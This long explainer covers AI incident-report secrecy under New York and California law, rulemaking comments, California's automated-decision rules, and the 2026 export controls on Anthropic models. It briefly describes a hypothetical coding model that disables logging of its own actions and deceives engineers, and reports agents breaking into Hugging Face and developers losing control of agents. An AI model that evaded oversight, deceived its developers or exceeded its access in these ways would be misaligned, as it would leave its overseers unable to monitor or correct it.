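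New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. In the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the exemption refers to internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption therefore does not cover them. A court would probably disagree, because the legislature's purpose is plain and section 1421 does deal with internal-use risk in the published framework.

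Older summaries of the New York law are unreliable because Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, then signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but an order to agencies cannot remove an exemption that the legislature enacted.

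In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the RAISE Act's sponsors claimed that it "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's law. The final text expands access for officials, but neither state gives the public a right to see the reports. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general and may weigh the risks of passing them on, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" those risks.

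### One incident report, part by part

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer discovers that a coding model it uses internally has switched off the logging of its own actions and misled engineers about it. This is a critical safety incident in both New York and California if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer reports it to New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services and to California's Office of Emergency Services. Both offices ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use. A journalist then asks both offices for the report and all related records.

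The journalist has no right to any of the four parts. Under FOIA an agency must normally black out the exempt passages and release the rest, but the state exemptions cover the whole report, so even the date can stay secret. California also exempts the whole of a warning from the developer's own staff. Members of the public can report incidents through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. Their reports also appear to be exempt once the state has them, but the people who wrote them can publish them.

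The journalist has better chances with the records around the report:

- **The office's own files.** Both laws exempt reports that the office receives. They do not mention its review procedures, its staffing or a log of how many reports arrived. The office would probably black out anything that repeats a report, and it could claim other exemptions, but a request for the log with company names removed is worth making.
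- **A copy in Washington.** Both states may pass reports to the federal government. FOIA would govern that copy, and a state exemption does not bind a federal agency, which would need Exemption 4 or some other federal ground. A careful developer would therefore mark its state filing as confidential commercial information.
- **The yearly reports.** California's first is due in January 2027, so this incident would have to wait for the next one. Very few companies are large enough to face the full duties, and an office that wants to keep them unrecognizable may have to leave out most of what is interesting.

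The developer's own website may have little information about the incident. The company must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in its next transparency report, but neither law requires it to publish an account of what happened.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

A California law that limits access to government records must state the interest it protects. In SB 53, the legislature found that publishing the reports could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". This is convincing for part of what the reports contain, since a useful incident report explains how a model got past its developer's controls, and an attacker could learn from it.

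Supporters also expect companies to report more if they do not fear publicity. Reporting is compulsory, and a large developer in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Confidentiality could still affect how much companies report, because the developer first decides whether an event meets the definition, and a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Nobody has measured whether confidentiality increases reporting by AI companies.

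New York has long used similar exemptions elsewhere. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-B* exempts local governments' reports of cyberattacks in almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *Section 2805-M* protects hospital incident reports from discovery in civil lawsuits as well as from records requests. The RAISE Act and SB 53 don't protect reports from discovery, so someone who sues a developer over an injury could still demand the incident report. Companies that worry more about lawsuits than about journalists therefore have a reason to write as little as possible, which weakens the argument that the exemption encourages candor.

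The case against secrecy is that it keeps outsiders from checking the company or the regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a state hearing on August 10, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so the official's reading is plausible, though it is more debatable under the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developers. People outside government could question that reading only because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators had published the details instead of giving them only to the state. Arnold and Llerena argued in Lawfare that the incident shows the law should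 require more information sharing.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. Many of the 80 incidents may have fallen below the SB 53 threshold. But the public learned the figure because an attorney general chose to sue, and no records request could have forced the state to hand over an incident report.

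The arguments for secrecy justify hiding technical details, perhaps for a year or two, but they are much weaker for the developer's name, the date, or the state's response to the incident. Legislators could have let the agencies release redacted reports, just as developers redact the documents they publish. Illinois has tried a compromise. The records exemption in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is broader than the other two and covers auditors' working papers. But from 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year, give it access to unredacted material, and publish the auditor's report with redactions. New York could move in the same direction without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider further publication requirements, including for information about past incidents.

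## Commenting on a proposed rule and judging the effect

If New York's new AI office proposes that developers publish more about past incidents, developers and safety groups will have to argue about it in public comments. Many comments say only that the writer supports or opposes a rule, and an agency can answer those in a sentence. A comment has legal force when it gives the agency a specific reason to change the rule, because a court may later ask how the agency responded to that reason.

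### Points an agency has to answer

The APA does not explicitly require agencies to answer comments, according to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Lower courts developed that duty, and the Supreme Court mentioned it in 2015. It covers "significant" comments, which courts usually define as those raising a point that, if correct, would require changing the rule.

Take again the imaginary testing rule. A developer that calls the rule a threat to innovation will probably get no real answer. It has better chances if it does one of the following:

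- It attaches results showing that a model can pass the required tests and still help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. The agency then has to explain why it trusts the tests.
- It offers an alternative, such as accepting the reports that developers already file in California. In 1983 the Supreme Court faulted the federal highway safety agency for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering a rule that required airbags alone.
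- It estimates the cost in hours and wages and shows the calculation. If the agency assumed 200 hours per report and the developer's last three took 900 each, the agency has to defend its figure or change it. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, a federal appeals court vacated a securities rule on share buybacks partly because the commission had not responded to the challengers' comments, according to Cooley PubCo (2024).
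- It argues that the Defense Production Act does not authorize the rule. Judges often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency, so lawyers put every argument they may need later into the docket.

A safety group can use the same methods to make a rule stricter. But comments are public, so a developer that wants to prove what testing costs may have to reveal information it would normally mark confidential.

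At a board meeting on April 4, 2025, Jennifer Urban, chair of California's privacy regulator, asked commenters to say how a rule would affect them and to suggest wording (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). She also praised 56 labor and civil liberties groups for agreeing on one comment instead of sending 50. EFF and two allies later filed a joint comment in the FTC's docket on AI accuracy. Another member of the California board recalled getting the same email every day for about 60 days and doubted that it was an effective way to raise concerns.

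### Ohio v. EPA

The Supreme Court gave comments more weight in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (June 2024). The EPA had written a plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts from 23 states into others. It set emission limits at the point where it judged that further spending by industry in those states would bring little extra benefit. Commenters warned that the plan might no longer make sense if some states dropped out. The EPA kept its limits and added a clause so that the plan would stay in force in the remaining states. Courts then blocked the EPA's action against about a dozen states, which removed them from the plan. Some of the other states and affected industries asked the Supreme Court to put the plan on hold.

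The Court did so by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the challengers were likely to win because the EPA had not explained why the same limits made sense for a smaller group of states. In the added clause, the EPA said that the plan would continue but not why it should.

Justice Barrett's dissent, which three other justices joined, argued that the limits did not depend on how many states took part. It also argued that nobody had raised this issue with "reasonable specificity", as the Clean Air Act requires, according to a digest by Midpage, a legal research service. The majority thought the EPA had enough notice. The dissenters had a fair point, since the commenters did not describe the problem the way the majority later did. After *Ohio*, a fairly general warning may be enough to oblige an agency to respond, but only a bare majority of the Court accepted one,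 so it is safer for commenters to describe the problem specifically.

The Supreme Court's stay of the EPA's ozone rule was a temporary order, so the Court judged only who was likely to win, but the ruling can still help opponents of an AI rule. Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* notes that an agency's inadequate answer to a challenge to its factual assumptions can nullify a whole rule, and that compliance costs a company cannot recover can justify a stay. A developer can therefore use its cost estimate first as a point the agency must answer, and later as evidence of harm when it asks a judge to suspend the rule.

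An agency has to respond to comments, but it can reject all of them if it gives good reasons. If it loses a lawsuit for failing to respond adequately, it can often issue the same rule again with a better explanation.

### How far a rule can change after comment

When an agency changes a proposed rule in response to a comment, the public has not seen the new version. Federal courts accept the change if the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that interested people should have foreseen it and commented. Otherwise the agency has to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

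The test is loose enough that lawyers on either side of a dispute can find a precedent. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department rule on home care workers that reversed the department's proposal, reasoning that anyone could see the department might decide against its own idea. Two years earlier the federal appeals court in Washington had thrown out an EPA interpretation that reversed the proposed one, calling it a "surprise switcheroo".

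For the testing rule, the agency could probably raise or lower the computing threshold after comment, especially if its notice had asked about the number. It could not safely add a licensing system, even if hundreds of commenters asked for one, because courts do not expect companies to watch other people's comments for possible changes to a rule. A group that wants licensing therefore has to get it into the proposal by petitioning or lobbying the agency before publication. People who like the proposal have reason to comment too, since an agency can usually drop a provision without another round of comment.

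### California's rules on automated decisions

Federal agencies have issued few binding rules on AI, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on reporting by developers never took effect. The best documented case comes from California, where the administrative procedure law requires an agency to summarize objections to a proposed rule and explain how it dealt with them.

A 2020 ballot measure required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on people's rights when businesses use "automated decisionmaking technology", but did not define the term. The agency's first discussion draft, in December 2023, covered software that merely helped a person decide, according to Inside Privacy, a law blog. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations*, published on November 22, 2024, was a little narrower, covering technology that used personal information to execute a decision, replace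 human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitate" it.

Under the final definition, the technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decisionmaking, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The first version would probably have covered an employer that ranks job applicants with software and has a recruiter study the ranking and the applications before choosing, but the final version does not. Covered businesses must tell people before using the technology, generally let them opt out, and explain the result on request.

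The California Privacy Protection Agency extended the comment period to February 19, 2025, because of the Los Angeles wildfires, and received 626 unique comments totaling more than 1,600 pages. At the April meeting, staff offered the board three replacement definitions. One followed the state government's rules for its own systems and would have covered tools that assist human decisions. Another followed European and Colorado privacy law. Businesses and trade groups had asked for the third, which applied only to "solely" automated decisions. One commenter argued that the statute allowed nothing broader, because "automated decisionmaking" is a European legal term for decisions made without people.

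Urban objected to the word "solely", citing a health insurer's doctor who had reportedly made 60,000 claim decisions in a month by checking a box. The board chose the version based on European and Colorado law, and the agency published a revised draft on May 9 and took comments until June 2. The table combines the staff's account, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, and the answers to second-round comments in the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*.

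| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | |
| Align the definition with European and Colorado law | Commenters who wanted consistent privacy laws | Adopted |
| Cover only solely automated decisions | Businesses and trade groups | Refused, though the final text comes close |
| Use the state government's broader definition | Some commenters | Refused |
| Remove profiling for behavioral advertising | Critics who said the draft reached a company's ads to its own customers | Adopted |
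| Remove the duties triggered by training AI | Several commenters | Removed from the opt-out rules, narrowed in the risk assessment rules |
| Protect trade secrets in explanations to consumers | Commenters worried about disclosure | Adopted |
| **Second round** | | |
| State that profiling counts only if it replaces human decisions | Commenters who feared the rules would catch routine personalization | Adopted as a clarification |
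| Exempt software that searches applications for keywords | Commenters who wanted a narrower definition | Refused |
| Cover tools that assist human decisions | Critics of the narrowing, including on workers' behalf | Refused |
| Require that human reviewers have enough time and resources | Commenters worried that people defer to machines | Refused; the agency answered that the text already implied it |

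The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from its list of significant decisions, but kept lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* had asked the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and which decisions affect "access to" services. The agency deleted both phrases, which removed the ambiguity but may not be the change the think tank wanted.

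Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency's estimate of first-year costs fell from about $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion after the changes. The estimate for the automated decision rules alone fell by 83%, according to the National Law Review. The agency's estimate of direct costs over ten years fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The automated decision rules account for $448 million of the lower figure, and cybersecurity audits, which have little to do with AI, account for 71%. The agency expected only 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses under its rules, to have to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

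Some of the saving came from a change in how the agency calculated costs. It had assumed that companies already using a cybersecurity framework would need 30% fewer hours for an audit. It then decided that existing law already requires security measures of every business, and applied the discount to all of them. It did not publish how much of the reduction came from this change, so the difference between the two totals overstates the value of the concessions. In its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the California Privacy Protection Agency also considered a less stringent alternative and a stricter one. It listed the first alternative at $7.8 billion, well above the $4.8 billion for the final rule. If the first alternative is the less stringent one, the agency probably had not recalculated its cost.

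The board voted 5–0 on July 24, 2025, to adopt the rules. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* reports that final approval came on September 23 and that the rules took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decisions.

### How much the comments achieved in California

Some edits are clearly linked to the comments. The agency wrote that it changed the main definition in response to commenters who wanted it closer to the laws of other jurisdictions. It also credited comments for the trade secret protection and for new definitions of housing, lending and healthcare. Board member Drew Liebert told people who had written in that "the agency is listening", according to MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans*.

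The general retreat is much harder to attribute to the comments. The agency had narrowed the definition between 2023 and 2024, before the formal comment period. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped write the ballot measure, had been objecting to the drafts for more than a year. The comments gave him evidence. At the April meeting he described a "wall of comments from industry", written separately by top law firms and citing precedents, and listed six likely legal challenges. The threat was credible, since the California Chamber of Commerce had sued the agency over earlier privacy rules in 2023. Urban replied that the agency's lawyers had considered those risks from the start. If so, the comments did more to make the board take the risks seriously than to inform it of them.

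Elected officials also pressed the board. Governor Newsom wrote that he was pleased with the April decision, so his letter cannot have caused it, but it may have helped the narrower draft survive. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, mentions suggestions from Newsom and about two dozen legislators that spring. Staff also told the board that a narrower rule would leave room for the legislature, which was considering its own AI bills.

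The refusals in the second round are just as hard to interpret. The agency had to submit its rules by November 2025 or start again with a new notice, a new economic study and another 45 days of comment. Any further substantive change would have used up time. The agency did add the wording on profiling, which it classified as a non-substantial change. It may have rejected good points raised in June because of the deadline.

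Both sides complained at the end. CalChamber wrote that its requests had fallen on "deaf ears" and called the economic analysis "paper-thin". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had argued that even the revised draft placed an impermissible burden on interstate commerce, but the agency went ahead. EPIC (2025) blamed "intense lobbying from Big Tech companies" for making the rules much weaker. Comparison with the first draft better supports EPIC's account of who won, but the public record doesn't show how much companies gained through their comments and how much through private meetings. A request for the board's emails and calendars might show this.

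### The AI Action Plan

Commenters had no such record to work with when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The Federal Register (2025) notice of February 6 invited views on how to strengthen American dominance in AI and avoid burdensome requirements. Because the notice was a request for information, the government had no duty to answer the comments. The White House (2025) later announced that it had published more than 10,000 of them. The docket kept by NITRD, the federal research coordination office that collected the comments, holds 10,068.

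OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and for freedom to train models on copyrighted works. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules. Anthropic asked for stricter export controls on chips, government testing of models for national security risks, and a large expansion of electricity supply. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted a moratorium on systems that could escape human control. The American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* found five recurring themes in organizations' comments, including infrastructure, export controls, and safety and security.

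The plan came out on July 23, 2025. It backed faster permits for data centers and power, better enforcement of export controls, government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, which was less than OpenAI wanted on state laws. It did not address copyright or the moratorium.

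Anthropic could therefore claim several successes, but so could any other commenter who wanted power plants or export controls. President Trump had set the plan's main goal in an executive order before the request went out, and the White House published no replies to the comments. Readers cannot tell from a match between a request and the plan which comments, if any, made a difference. The docket may be most useful to outsiders, who can quote what each company asked for if it later changes its position.

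### Research on whose comments change rules

Political scientists have tried to measure commenters' influence by checking whether final rules moved in the direction their comments requested. In *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Marissa Martino Golden studied comments on 11 proposed rules at three federal agencies and found no undue influence by business. When commenters disagreed, the agencies tended to listen to those who supported the agency's position.

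*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) reached a different result with a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not anyone else. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

The larger study deserves more weight, and the California case is more consistent with it because the agency there moved toward its industry critics. Neither study can show that the comments caused the changes. Companies that file comments also meet officials, and their comments may succeed because they contain better data or a more believable threat to sue. Both samples predate Regulations.gov and today's mass email campaigns. They also leave out what lobbyists achieve before a proposal appears, which may be the larger part of their influence.

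### Mass, fake and AI-written comments

The worst documented abuse took place in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from favoring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general found that 18 million of the 22 million comments the commission received were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry paid for millions of the fake comments. Investigators traced another 7.7 million, which supported the rules, to one college student who had used invented names.

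The fake comments probably had little legal effect. Commenters do not vote on a rule, and the commission said it relied on the substance of comments, not their number. An appeals court largely upheld the repeal in 2019. Fake comments do more harm where officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, as elected politicians and local boards often do.

AI makes such campaigns cheaper and harder to spot, because each message can be worded differently. According to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that automated campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules had raised concerns that they misrepresented public opinion, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen out AI-written comments. In Southern California, the regional air quality agency became suspicious of a batch of emails because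 of their wording and metadata. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied had not written anything. Five replies are too few to estimate how many emails were fake, and the agency did not establish that AI wrote them. The agency is considering a system to check that commenters are human.

Agencies commonly group identical comments and answer them once. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every agency a year to adopt a policy on how it posts and considers mass and computer-generated comments. Agencies should be careful about filtering comments, because whether a comment is significant depends on its content. If a small company files a sound objection to a cost estimate under its own name, the agency has to respond even if a chatbot drafted it. Used this way, AI could help small firms and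 volunteer groups that can't afford the lawyers who impressed Mactaggart.

### When agencies use AI to read comments

Agencies have also begun to use AI to analyze the comments they receive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report that gave these examples. Former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn actions taken with such tools, because agencies must show reasoned decisions and usually nobody can explain how an AI system reached its conclusion.

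Using software to group duplicate comments is low risk, and a court is unlikely to care how they were sorted if staff then read the results. Sorting by sentiment is riskier, because sentiment is a poor guide to what matters legally. A company that supports a rule but shows that one of the rule's tests does not work would count as a supporter, and if nobody read past that label, the agency might never answer the point. Under *Ohio*, that could be enough for a court to suspend the rule. The agency could not easily fix the omission in court, because judges normally assess a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it issued it.

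Drafting rules with AI carries a related risk. If a model supplies a justification that no official examined, or cites a study that does not exist, opponents can discover this by comparing the rule with the docket. They would not need to prove that AI wrote it, because a rule based on missing evidence is arbitrary no matter who drafted it. Proving that staff never read the comments would be harder and would probably require the kind of records that Democracy Forward has sued for. Commenters can state their main objection in the first paragraph, under a heading that names the relevant section of the rule, so that a person or program skimming thousands of files is less likely to miss it.

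## When the government acts without asking for comments

The federal government has made some of its most forceful decisions about AI without opening a docket, so the public could not comment on them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the company shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

### Ways around the docket

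An agency that wants to avoid a comment period has five main options. The two least familiar are the interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency takes comments, and the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs an export license.

| Route | Who has to obey | What the government gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interim final rule** | Everyone the rule covers | Binding force before anyone can object | In most fields it needs "good cause" to hurry, and a court may cancel the rule if the cause is weak |
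| **Guidance** | Formally nobody | Influence over companies that fear a lawsuit | It cannot enforce the document as law |
| **Contract and license terms** | Companies that sell to the government or need its permission | Terms it can negotiate in private, one company at a time | Any hold over companies that want neither |
| **Voluntary framework** | Nobody | Access and information that no statute entitles it to | Any company can refuse or leave |
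| **Is-informed letter** | The company that receives it | Binding force the same day, in secret | A general standard that other companies can follow |

The government can make policy through license terms. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chips to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. In December he set the share at 25% for the more advanced H200, with similar arrangements for AMD and Intel, and in January 2026 he imposed the 25% charge by proclamation. An article in Lawfare argues that the charge violates the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute on exports of commercial technology with military uses, and that companies and states can sue to stop it. The chipmakers have the clearest grounds to sue, but they may be reluctant to because they want the licenses.

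### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration used an interim final rule for its most ambitious AI export policy. In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to many countries. It also created a control category for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. The department set May 15 as the deadline for both compliance and comments.

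On May 13 the department, now under Trump, announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime, so in practice the press release was enough to stop enforcement. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a "non-enforcement policy".

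An ordinary regulation would have been harder to drop, because the new administration would have had to repeal it through notice and comment. ECRA exempts export controls from that procedure and from court review under the APA. The Biden administration could therefore bind the chip industry without first answering comments, but supporters of the caps had no good way to sue when Trump's officials dropped the limits.

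The change also removed the planned control category for model weights. When officials decided a year later that two models were dangerous, they had no published rule on AI models to apply.

### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a license. The company received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Protect Democracy says in its complaint that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had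 no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and it often follows them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But it had never used one to control access to an AI model, or to cover every foreigner. Lutnick cited a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation on exports that may help foreign military intelligence. That regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers also disputed whether letting someone use a model counts as an export.

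Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the evidence. Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safety controls, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. The public could not tell who was right because neither side had to put its test results in a docket, as a rulemaking would have required.

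More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter dated June 14 asking for an end to the controls and a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had skipped a public notice process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies.

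Meanwhile Anthropic held daily talks with the government. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. He cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

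### Why the APA does not cover export controls

Functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The Commerce Department therefore does not have to propose an export control, take comments or wait 30 days. Companies also cannot use the APA to argue that a control is arbitrary and capricious, so a judge would not ordinarily review the administrative record. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, the government did have to hand over its record, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called "slim".

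Officials defend such exemptions by saying that goods and know-how can leave the country during a comment period, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess foreign policy. The previous export statute had a similar exemption. An appendix to a report on export controls by the National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, argued that judges could review more of these decisions without harming national security if they avoided political questions. Congress kept the exemption in 2018.

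ECRA preserves some oversight. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to a single company does not amend them. ECRA's exemption from the APA does not cover FOIA (5 U.S.C. 552), so anyone can request an is-informed letter and the tests behind it, though the department will probably withhold them under ECRA's secrecy provision.

Challengers can still sue on other grounds:

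- **The department exceeded its powers.** Courts can hear this claim even without the APA, but the challenger usually has to show a plain violation of the statute. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the shipping company argued that export rules made it liable for packages it could not realistically check. It lost, and lost again on appeal in 2022.
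- **The action violates the Constitution.** A developer could claim that officials took away its business without due process, or that model outputs are speech that the First Amendment protects.
- **The penalty is unlawful.** A company can disobey the letter and contest the fine at a hearing, where the APA's procedures apply. Few companies would try this, since they might also face criminal charges.

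*Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law about an earlier expansion of export controls, calls suits in US courts relative long shots. The end of Chevron deference helps these challengers less than it helps others, because the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended it, on the APA's section on judicial review, which ECRA makes inapplicable.

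### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, tested these arguments by suing in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had a contract to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

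Legion argued that the directive exceeded ECRA, violated the APA, and conflicted with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. The ECRA claim was the most promising because Lutnick had stretched a regulation about a few countries to cover the whole world. On the APA, Legion would have had to persuade the judge that the exemption does not protect an action outside the department's powers, which is nearly the same argument as the ECRA claim. The 1977 law bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable's outputs qualify. But Lutnick had not relied on that law, and the export regulations lack the same limit, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay.

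The judge never had to choose between these arguments, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and the company dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

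Legion would have struggled to continue its suit, because a federal court cannot decide a dispute that has ended unless the government might do the same thing again. Courts are not always convinced of that risk. In an arms manufacturer's suit over the State Department's export decisions, the D.C. Circuit (2007) saw no reasonable expectation of a repeat after the department changed its mind, so it dismissed the appeal and vacated the lower court's opinion. Legion had a better argument, because the Commerce Department had kept its claim of authority and could send another letter at any time. Even so, a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay lawyers for a ruling that would mostly benefit others.

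A plaintiff that wants a ruling next time should sue within days and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue before hearing the full case. Legion waited 11 days, which would be quick for almost any other kind of lawsuit.

### Executive Order 14409 and GOLD EAGLE

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for the framework that Protect Democracy later requested under FOIA. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, uses the classified tests to decide how strong a model's hacking abilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, through which developers could do three things:

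1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government gets 30 days of access to a model, before any outside partner does. Protect Democracy calls this access "exclusive", though the order does not use that word. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

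The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure within 30 days. Its members were to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which ones to patch first. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, 12 days late. The short press release did not name the participating companies or give their terms or the program's legal authority. Protect Democracy points out that the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information shields participating companies from liability but does not authorize the government to run a clearinghouse.

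Under Trump's order, the section on frontier models cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a license to give foreigners its newest models. Lutnick's requirement did not technically contradict the order, because he imposed it under the export law and the restriction covers only that section of the order. A developer could not have sued over a contradiction anyway, because the order's final section states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

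### When a voluntary scheme becomes a rule

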